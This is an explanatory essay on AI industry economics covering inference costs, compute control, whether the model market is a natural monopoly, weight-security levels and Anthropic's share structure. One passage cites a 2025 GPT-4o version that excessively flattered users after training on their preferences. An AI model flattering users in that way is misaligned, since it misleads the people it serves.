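
In the earlier example, a seller spent $1 billion on development and $1 a year on each user. Raising the cost per user to $60 gives:

| Users | Average cost at $1 per user | Average cost at $60 per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $101 | $160 |
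| 100 million | $11 | $70 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $61 |
| 2 billion | $1.50 | $60.50 |

If running the model costs $1 per user, the seller with 10 million users has an average cost about 50 times that of the seller with a billion. If it costs $60, the average cost is less than three times as high. At $60, a seller with 100 million users might keep its customers by offering slightly better service, because its average cost is only $9 per user higher than that of the seller with a billion.

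The $60 is an illustration, and the average chatbot user costs far less to serve. OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, divided by the roughly 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week by December, comes to about $10 per person. At that rate, the average total cost per user is $110 for a seller with 10 million users and $11 for a seller with a billion, so the smaller seller's cost is ten times as high.

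Some users cost much more than $60. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents, copies of the model working on their own, used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. Even at $1.67 per million tokens, the lowest cost in the batching example, the job would cost $350, as much as 35 average ChatGPT users cost in a year. As people give agents more work like this, the cost per user will depend less on the number of users than on how much each one asks for.

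A fixed cost of $1 billion is also too low for a leading developer. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent on research and development at a rate of about $34 billion a year. If that is the fixed cost and each user adds $60, the average cost per user is $3,460 for 10 million users and $94 for a billion, and the larger seller's advantage is back to about 37 to 1. Running costs therefore weaken the advantage of size only if they are large compared with development costs, and so far both have been growing.

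### Does expensive inference make the weights less valuable?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift in spending from training to inference would change who benefits from having a model. He starts from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering and tend to do better when they work for longer. A developer can therefore get better answers either by training a stronger model or by using more compute on each answer. Ord's rule of thumb is that 100 times as much inference compute improves results about as much as 25 times as much training compute.

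The developer pays for training only once, but whoever runs the model pays for inference on every task. After training, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that these chips could run millions of copies at once. If each task needed 100 times as much inference, the chips could handle only 1% as many tasks, which would reduce a million working copies to 10,000. The developer could still make more copies of the file, but it would have no chips to run them.

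Ord similarly concludes that stealing a model is less valuable when each task requires more inference. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train, and a thief wants it to do a billion tasks a year at $1.67 per million tokens. If each task takes 10,000 tokens, the thief spends about $17 million a year on inference and avoids almost the entire combined cost of training and a year's use. If each task takes a million tokens, inference costs $1.67 billion, and the theft saves less than a quarter of that combined cost. Open weights also become less valuable, because people who download them get the training for free but still pay for inference. Ord adds that higher costs per customer might leave more room for smaller companies.

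He presents this as one possible future, in which training stays near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while inference grows a hundredfold. In another, developers use the extra inference during training, by letting a model work on problems at length and then training a new model to reach the same results more directly. The inference then becomes part of the fixed cost, and the weights become more valuable again. OpenAI's accounts don't match the first scenario, since the company still spends more on research and development than on serving customers.

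In a later essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, improves models mainly by getting them to make good use of longer answers. The gains therefore add a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the costs may not last. It accepts that harder tasks can be expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

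Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If costs fell fivefold to tenfold every year, two to three years of decline would offset the hundredfold rise in inference that Ord considers.

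Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because models below some size probably can't do general work, however well developers train them. The estimate may also be too favourable, since small models trained using larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere.

Someone who has a copy of an older model gets only part of the savings when the cost of running AI falls. Cheaper chips and better software make the old model less expensive to run. But part of the decline comes from new models that do the same work with fewer weights or fewer tokens, and a thief with last year's weights doesn't have those models. To get the full savings, the thief would have to steal a newer model or wait for somebody to publish an equivalent one.

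Companies can need more chips even as costs fall. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its compute expense still rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Customers used the cheaper models for more work, and the company also had new models to train.

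Epoch AI's reply is therefore strongest for people who need only a fixed level of ability, such as a firm that wants a model to sort its invoices. The weights and a modest number of chips will soon be enough for them. The reply is weaker for people who have to beat a rival. If both sides have the same weights and more inference produces better results, the side with more chips has an advantage. Cheaper inference lets both sides do more but doesn't change which one is ahead.

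### Control through chips

Any number of people can use copies of a model's weights at once, but computing capacity used for one job is unavailable for others, so chip owners have to decide whose jobs to run. The weights of a very large model are of little use to someone who cannot get enough chips to run it, so chip owners have some control over models that belong to others.

Anthropic depends on such owners. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it in AI (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". To reduce the risk, it has built software that distributes work among several kinds of chips at different suppliers, and has begun leasing dedicated data centres. Rijo reports that by November Anthropic had signed contracts worth about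 $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure over the next two decades.

Anthropic also rents capacity from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for compute at the Colossus and Colossus 2 data centres in Tennessee, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice (Quartz, 2026). SpaceX could therefore withdraw much of the capacity behind Claude without having a copy of the weights. It would lose $15 billion a year in rent, and Anthropic could move some of the work elsewhere, though perhaps only at the higher prices it already pays for compute at short notice. Owning the chips lets a supplier withhold capacity, but does not by itself let it change how the model behaves.

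Differences between countries are larger still. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of energy, but US export controls have kept Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's in performance and efficiency.

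*Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. If that capacity is 7% of Colossus 2's, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Huawei could receive a trillion-weight model over an ordinary fast connection in under half an hour, but building a second Horinger would cost billions of dollars and take tens of thousands of chips that Huawei could have used elsewhere.

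A comparison of two sites is more informative about training than about inference, because training benefits from having many chips in one place, whereas inference can run in many smaller data centres. The total supply of chips is a better guide to inference capacity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by their performance and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, so this figure compares the two manufacturers rather than the compute available in each country.

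Memory is one of the main bottlenecks. Epoch AI's longer study of Huawei's plans estimates that the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because they are scarce. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported the decision in September 2026, two months after Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3. American hosting companies such as Fireworks now run that model on servers in the United States. Moonshot can still use the weights they copied, but each chip Huawei sold abroad would leave one fewer for its customers in China.

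## Whether the market for AI models is a natural monopoly

In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, Vipra and Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. When they revised the paper a year later as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and the leaders were competing fiercely. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might become much more concentrated.

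### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of data, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning the model for a particular purpose adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it adds a variable cost. The fixed cost produces economies of scale, as with any digital good. It also produces economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate specialists could. If pre-training costs $1 billion and each of ten applications costs another $10 million to fine-tune, one developer can offer all ten for $1.1 billion. Ten specialists that each pre-trained their own model would spend $10.1 billion in total.

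The fixed cost has also been rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems, the most capable of their time, has roughly tripled every year. In the standard model, the number of firms is √(S/F), where S is customers' spending and F is the fixed cost, so the effect depends on whether spending keeps up. Suppose a market has room for five firms. If the fixed cost triples and spending only doubles, there is room for four, but if spending quadruples, all five can stay. Korinek and Vipra did not know which would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which shows that spending can grow faster than a fixed cost that triples every year, although one company's growth may not match the whole market's.

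Fierce competition does not rule out a later monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered quickly and lost money for years because each hoped to end up dominant. The losses eventually drove most of them out, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. The survivors benefited from economies of scale and scope, network effects, the data they collected from users and people's reluctance to change provider. Korinek and Vipra think network effects matter much less for AI models, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when another person joins. The other forces apply to AI models as well as to digital platforms.

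The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give more weight to data. If users' questions and reactions help improve a model, the company with the most users gets the most recent and relevant training data. Its model then improves faster and attracts still more users. They expect that in some fields, and perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models will emerge for each type of application.

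A developer's other businesses can also protect it from competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Google is active in all four, and a company in that position can give its own model cheaper computing or build it into programs people already use. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary of the economist Gans's research that he had Claude write, adds that an established company's model may be hard to dislodge, even if it is worse than a newcomer's, when it is part of a platform with strong network effects.

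The answer can therefore depend on which market one tests. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, covered only pre-trained foundation models, according to Coggle's online outline *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. RAND's researchers drew up general criteria for natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers produce these models, and applied them to the market at the time. The adaptation matters because the classic natural monopolies are industries such as railways, whose tracks last for decades, whereas a leading model can be out of date within months.

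The leading AI models were closely matched in November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra collected rankings from a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. OpenAI's model ranked first, but it had only a 55% chance of beating Google DeepMind's second-placed model on a given request, and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which was fourth. The third-placed model came from xAI, which Elon Musk had founded less than two years earlier. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months.

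Sales were much less evenly divided among companies. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, 39% through its own products and 30% through Microsoft's. Google had 7%. Most rivals had not yet caught up with GPT-4 at that point, but Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue a year later.

### How cheaply a rival can catch up

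Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, but they argue that the fixed cost is small relative to the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, compared with about $5 billion for inference and more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025. On those figures, several companies could each develop a model and make money.

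But one training run is only part of the fixed cost. A developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and work on the next model, and it would fall behind if it stopped this spending. In early 2026, OpenAI spent more on research and development than it earned in revenue, so by that measure the fixed cost is very large, even in a market this big.

Goldstein and Salib rely more heavily on fast followers, developers that match the leading model some months later at much lower cost. Their main example is DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, yet V3 was much better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure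 leaves out research too, and that other developers can now use DeepSeek's published methods to train a similar model for about $5 million.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that matching the best model six months later is cheap, but their example combines two comparisons. The six-month delay is between GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3, and they give no training cost for GPT-4o. V3's cost is low compared with that of GPT-4, which was about 21 months old when V3 came out. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. On its own, that would reduce the cost by only about 40% in six months.

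The cost of catching up looks lower when one compares it with what the leader is spending now. Suppose the leader's newest model costs $1 billion, its spending has tripled every year, and the cost of reaching a given quality halves every eight months. A follower then faces these costs:

| Age of the model it wants to match | What the leader paid | What the follower pays now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $580 million | $340 million |
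| 12 months | $330 million | $120 million |
| 24 months | $110 million | $14 million |

Staying six months behind costs about a third of the leader's current spending, which few companies can afford. Staying a year behind costs about an eighth. DeepSeek did better than these rates imply, since 21 months of decline would have lowered the cost from $100 million to only about $16 million. Followers can save more by avoiding the leader's failed experiments or by distillation.

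A follower's model may also be only slightly worse than the leader's. Developers have found that a model's ability tends to follow a power law, rising with training compute but more and more slowly. If a model's score were proportional to the tenth root of its training compute, doubling the score would take 1,024 times the compute, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still reach 79% of the leader's score.

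Whether 79% is good enough depends on the work. It may well be enough for sorting invoices, but if customers agree on which answers are better and care a great deal about the difference, the superstar effect can give the leader most of the sales even when its advantage is small. Goldstein and Salib's own description of the market allows for this, because in it a leader can charge monopoly prices for whatever its model can do that no open-weight model can.

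Followers also need money. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech found that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue. That is about six times as much revenue as open models for the same amount of use. Open models help keep prices down but earn little to fund their successors. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising. A developer without another business needs investors or a government willing to pay for the next model, so fast following could slow even if it remained technically easy.

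### Whether user data protects the leader

Goldstein and Salib argue that the data loop is much weaker than it was when models improved mainly by learning from more text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, often using difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems. Progress depends on good problems and realistic virtual environments for the model to work in, which engineers can build without any customers.

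Narechania and Sitaraman had expected almost the opposite. They listed reinforcement learning among the methods that could create strong data-network effects, because they were thinking of models that keep learning from customers' use. In the training that Goldstein and Salib describe, the model learns from problems its developer has prepared. Whether reinforcement learning creates these effects therefore depends mainly on where the developer gets the problems.

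Even where user data does help, the company with the most data will not necessarily pull further ahead. According to a result Korinek and Vipra report from Gans's technical survey, learning from data can favour a lagging firm if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. Suppose a model's error rate halves whenever its data doubles. A leader with 100 million conversations makes mistakes in 1% of its answers, while a rival with 10 million makes mistakes in 10%. If both double their data, their error rates fall to 0.5% and 5%, so the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 4.5.

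Too much user feedback can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, which they take as a sign that OpenAI had trained it too much on what people liked. They concede that user data might become important again for jobs that a computer cannot easily simulate. For instance, a model might learn an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. But they doubt that the amount of such data would be the main constraint, and the developer might well have to pay the person for providing it.

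Their argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easy. It applies less to what Gans calls input data, which a model uses when it answers a question. An assistant that can read a customer's emails and calendar may give more useful answers than a better model that cannot. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) describe personalised agents as the next area of competition. Such personal data doesn't improve the model for everyone else, so it creates no network effect, but it gives each customer a reason to stay.

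Virtual environments are a fixed cost too. A developer that builds a good one can use it to train every later model, while a later competitor has to build or buy its own. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken the advantage of having many users and make a large research budget more important.

### Whether temporary profits pay for innovation

Goldstein and Salib also think that some market power at the frontier is useful. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their theory of growth through innovation. In Goldstein and Salib's reading, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to make them try, but not so much that they cannot profit from success. A patent similarly rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. In AI, the leader can charge high prices for a few months before followers catch up, and then has to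 develop something better.

In this account, whether a developer recovers its investment depends heavily on how long its lead lasts. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model and keeps its lead for six months has to earn about $167 million a month above its running costs to recover the money. If followers catch up in three months, it needs about $333 million a month. Very fast followers could therefore discourage developers from investing in new models.

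Investors have so far paid for much of frontier research, although Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs with revenue. Investors who finance losses on OpenAI's scale presumably expect large profits later, as investors in the early digital platforms did. Short-lived leads over competitors may prove profitable enough to fund frontier research indefinitely, but the companies' accounts do not yet show this.

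### Prices and market shares in 2026

The broadest evidence on competition comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD found that between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and prices fell by nearly 80% after adjusting for quality.

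The brief also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", the models that offer the best performance at a given price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from 2 to 8. Models typically stayed on it for only a few months, and both newcomers and large technology companies gained and lost places. The eight developers' models are not necessarily equally capable, because a weaker model can qualify if it is cheap enough. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, with almost all the leading models coming from the United States or China.

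Hosted models have become much cheaper, but competition from free models has not driven their prices to zero. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, and the more capable GPT-5 launched in August 2025 at $1.25. In late 2026, Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, when anyone could already download Kimi K3 for free.

Revenue shares also shifted quickly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures imply that Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about 45% in the first quarter of 2026 to 63% in the third. These shares leave out Google and every other developer, and they are a poor guide to the number of users, since many people use ChatGPT for free. But the shift makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's early lead had made its position secure.

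### What could end fast following

Developers that trail the leaders depend partly on what the leaders release. They can study a public model, train on its outputs and see which of its abilities customers will pay for. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories shared their research on model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that competition has since made them more secretive. A developer that also kept its best model for its own use would give rivals even less to work from, and comparisons between public models would understate its lead.

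A private model would be especially valuable if it could speed up AI research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which the laboratory with the best model makes faster progress on the next one. In 2024, Google reported that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code. Korinek and Vipra think that if a model could eventually improve itself without human help, its developer might leave all competitors behind and gain a large monopoly.

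The loop can widen the gap in ability without putting the follower further behind in time. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and a new model doubles the speed of research in any laboratory that has it. The leader builds the model in January and the follower builds an equivalent in July. In between, the leader does research that would have taken twelve months at the old pace, while the follower does six months' worth, so the gap grows from six months' worth of research to twelve. From July the follower also works at double speed and can cover that distance in six months, so it is still six months behind, but its models are much less capable than the leader's. Measuring only the delay would not reveal this wider gap in ability.

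Progress may also become harder. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, doubling the speed of research only keeps progress at its old pace. Followers can also benefit from AI research assistants if the leader sells access to its best ones. If the leader keeps them private, followers lose that benefit, so secrecy and automated research together threaten competition more than either would alone.

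Limits on chips could also lengthen the delay. At the rates used in the table above, a follower that could spend only 4% as much on training as the leader would be about 18 months behind. Küsters and Kullas consider compute the industry's most significant bottleneck. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were due to spend $660 billion in 2026. Companies with their own data centres can also better withstand rising energy costs and shortages of parts.

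US export controls add to the problem for Chinese developers, who make two of the model families on Goldstein and Salib's list of fast followers, DeepSeek and Qwen. If the only companies able to stay close to the leader were American ones with enormous budgets, there might still be several, but they would mostly be companies already at the frontier, and they would be less likely to give their models away.

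### A few leading firms or one that cannot be challenged

The evidence supports the claim that a few firms can supply the world with the most capable models, but not the stronger claim that one firm's lead is secure. A firm with a secure lead would keep it through several generations of models, and could raise its prices or let quality slip without losing many customers. In the period up to 2026, however, prices fell, newcomers reached the frontier and there was a large shift in revenue within six months. Google was the obvious candidate for monopolist in 2017, as Goldstein and Salib point out, because it had money, data centres and the design on which today's language models are based, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

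Differences between products can also keep several companies in business. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. One model may be better at programming and another at mathematics, so a customer may pay for both.

Counting AI developers can exaggerate how independent they are. The OECD reports that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI models use. Five developers that rent from the same cloud company all depend on its decisions. Customers outside the United States and China may also have five suppliers but depend on only two governments, which can order those suppliers to stop serving them.

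Competition limits a supplier's prices more reliably than it limits people's dependence on that supplier. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, but fierce competition keeps its profits to 1% of that. Goldstein and Salib describe the companies as immensely powerful, even though none has any monopoly power. A customer unhappy with one company's prices or behaviour could switch, but only to one of the other three.

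### Remedies and the causes they address

Since concentration can have several causes, a remedy that works against one may do nothing about another:

| Cause | Proposed remedy | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A large company absorbs a rival | Merger control | Existing developers stay independent |
| A cloud company favours its own model | Separation or equal access | Outside developers can compete on equal terms |
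| Customers find it hard to switch | Common technical standards | Newcomers can win customers more easily |
| Frontier models cost too much to develop | A public developer or subsidies | The market gains a supplier |
| The leader's AI speeds up its own research | Sharing of research and tools | Followers can keep up |
| A new model is briefly unmatched | Nothing for now | Followers catch up without help |

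Merger control cannot prevent a monopoly if one company builds better models, and companies have found ways around it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and agreed to pay $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving authorities stronger powers to act before a deal goes through, because undoing a deal later does not return the trade secrets already transferred.

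For companies that own several layers of the industry, Narechania and Sitaraman favour structural separation, which forbids a firm in one line of business from entering another. A US law of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in, so that they had no reason to favour their own shipments. A similar rule for AI could stop a cloud company from offering its own models. A weaker rule would allow this if the company treated other developers equally. Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce, because a regulator can see whether a company owns a model developer more easily than whether it gives that developer better terms. However, Korinek and Vipra note that a combined company may charge less than separate companies would, because it doesn't add a profit margin at every layer.

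Common standards can make it easier for customers to change supplier. Telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when moving to a competitor, and Narechania and Sitaraman think AI could benefit from similar rules. Korinek and Vipra suggest standard interfaces, so that a business could replace one model with another without rewriting its software.

Traditional utility regulation allows a single supplier but controls what it charges. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist, which can charge both for access and for each use, and show why controlling only one of these charges may not be enough. Suppose a firm gains $100 a year from using a model ten times, and the supplier charges $40 for access and $6 per use. If a regulator caps the charge per use at $2, the supplier can raise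 the access fee to $80 and still collect the whole $100. Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating both charges and helping displaced workers find other jobs can together make the country better off.

Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a disaster for AI. A regulator would have to decide which improvements were worth paying for, and even leading researchers disagree about how the technology will develop. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. Utility regulation is also a poor remedy for concentration of control, because it could keep prices low while leaving one company in charge of the only widely used model.

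A public developer would add a supplier with different owners, but it would need an enormous budget to compete at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib point to rumours that Meta offered individual engineers pay packages worth $100 million. They expect government money to displace private investment that would have happened anyway, and they would support a public laboratory only for goals that companies neglect. Narechania and Sitaraman are more favourable to public options, partly because they doubt that open models can provide enough competition. Open models still have to run on chips and cloud services that a few companies control. Phone operating systems also have little competition even though Google's Android is open source, since the only practical alternative is Apple's.

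If AI began to accelerate the leading company's progress, requiring that company to share its research would help rivals keep up. But sharing would also reduce the reward for being first, and Korinek and Vipra warn that spreading research on highly capable models could create safety risks. They also propose giving outsiders quick access to a leading company's best tools, which would help rivals with their own research without revealing how the tools work.

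Goldstein and Salib prefer, at least for now, to do nothing about market power. That is reasonable if the only problem is a lead of a few months. The OECD warns that acting early may hold back innovation, while acting late may let a few companies become too entrenched to dislodge. Waiting is therefore safest if regulators can tell when followers have begun to fall behind, which would require knowing about the models that developers use internally as well as the ones they sell.

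## Who can copy, change or withdraw a model

Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, so the model is easier to keep scarce than most digital goods. A film, for example, has to reach the viewer's device before anyone can watch it. The people best placed to copy, alter or switch off the model work for the developer, so it matters a great deal how many of them must agree before one of them can act.

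### How owners keep the file to themselves

A model's answers contain far less data than the model itself. In the earlier batching example, 16 chips wrote 8,000 tokens a second for all their users together, which is about 32 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. If the line out of those machines could carry no more than this, a 2-terabyte model would take about two years to cross it, instead of 27 minutes on a fast line. RAND interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and they disagreed about such limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cost little, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

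Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key, the secret number that unscrambles it. The owner can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that uses the key on request but never reveals it. However, chips normally need readable weights to do their calculations, so the host has to decrypt them whenever the model runs. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Commercial AI chips still had gaps in March 2026, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection.

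Most employees who work with a model do not need to read its weights. An engineer can test or fine-tune it through software that returns results without revealing the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access them. Some insisted that a company could not secure the weights without cutting that number to perhaps a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Companies also log who has accessed the weights, which helps them identify who copied them but may not prevent the first copy.

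The law also deters unauthorised copying. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Good access controls therefore also strengthen a developer's case in court. Employment contracts and customer licences can forbid copying too. But a court cannot recall every copy of a file, and trade-secret protection generally ends once the information is public.

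Even if a developer keeps a model's file secure, others may learn how to make a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can pass some of them on. Access controls therefore protect the current model better than they protect the developer's lead.

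### Security levels and what developers report

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for model weights, according to how capable an attacker each could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access |
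| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Central storage, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully separate network, supervised access for everyone |

SL3 is the first level that counts insiders among the attackers and the first that includes approval by several people. A company at SL2 may therefore be reasonably safe from outside hackers, but a single employee could still take the model. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. A few thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

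The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers do not publish their security levels. She expected the practice of keeping model weights on laptops to become rarer, but said that some researchers still did it. A company that allowed this would not reach even SL2 on RAND's scale.

Developers that disclose how they protect model weights usually publish a list of measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it limited how much data could leave the systems holding those weights. Such announcements are useful evidence of policy, but outsiders can't tell from them how often the company grants exceptions.

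Developers are still far from the security described in the 2026 draft standard. Its contributors, who include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only code that the company has tested and signed. The enclaves would sit on a network isolated from the outside world. Two people would have to authorise each critical operation, and even staff with the highest clearance would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas.

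A model on a network with no outside connection cannot answer the public's questions. The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. RAND likewise made an exception for models in commercial use and called for more research on protecting them at SL5. For now, an owner has to choose between offering a model to the whole world and giving it the strongest protection, but the argument about control assumes the owner can do both.

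Stricter security also changes who has power inside the company. If a developer cuts the number of people with access to the weights from 500 to 20, theft becomes less likely, but a smaller group holds all the access. Whether that group is dangerous depends on how many of its members must act together to copy the weights. Any of the 20 could copy them alone unless copying requires several people, for example three.

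### Access, authority and ownership

Control over a model consists of technical access, authority and ownership, which different people usually hold. Technical access is the practical ability to reach the weights or the machines that run them. Engineers and others with passwords or keys have it, though an engineer who can log in to a server may have no right to change anything on it. Authority is the right to tell those people what to do. Executives have it from day to day, under a board of directors that can dismiss them. Ownership brings votes, mainly on who sits on the board, but even a majority shareholder may have no password for any server.

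The number of people who must agree also depends on the action. Suppose a host requires two engineers to approve any copy of the weights that leaves its systems, and an engineer and a reviewer to approve any new version. To limit the damage from a faulty model, it lets whoever is on duty take the model offline without anyone else's approval. This is sensible if colleagues can restore the service within minutes, because a mistaken withdrawal is much easier to undo than a leak. But even a brief interruption could be serious for a hospital that depends on the model.

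An executive with no technical access can order any of these actions, but needs key-holders who will obey. Copying a model on an executive's order therefore takes at least three people, the executive and two willing engineers. Directors can instruct or replace the chief executive, who then has to find people to carry out the decision.

Some of the suppliers that could withhold computing capacity from Anthropic are also shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately when it went public already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no general votes, but their contracts set out what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner stresses that these contractual rights are not evidence of pressure on the company.

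### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, when it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Buyers received a claim on its profits and very little power over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Share of general votes | Claim on profits |
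|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | 49.9% | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | None, but votes on a few specified matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | Yes |

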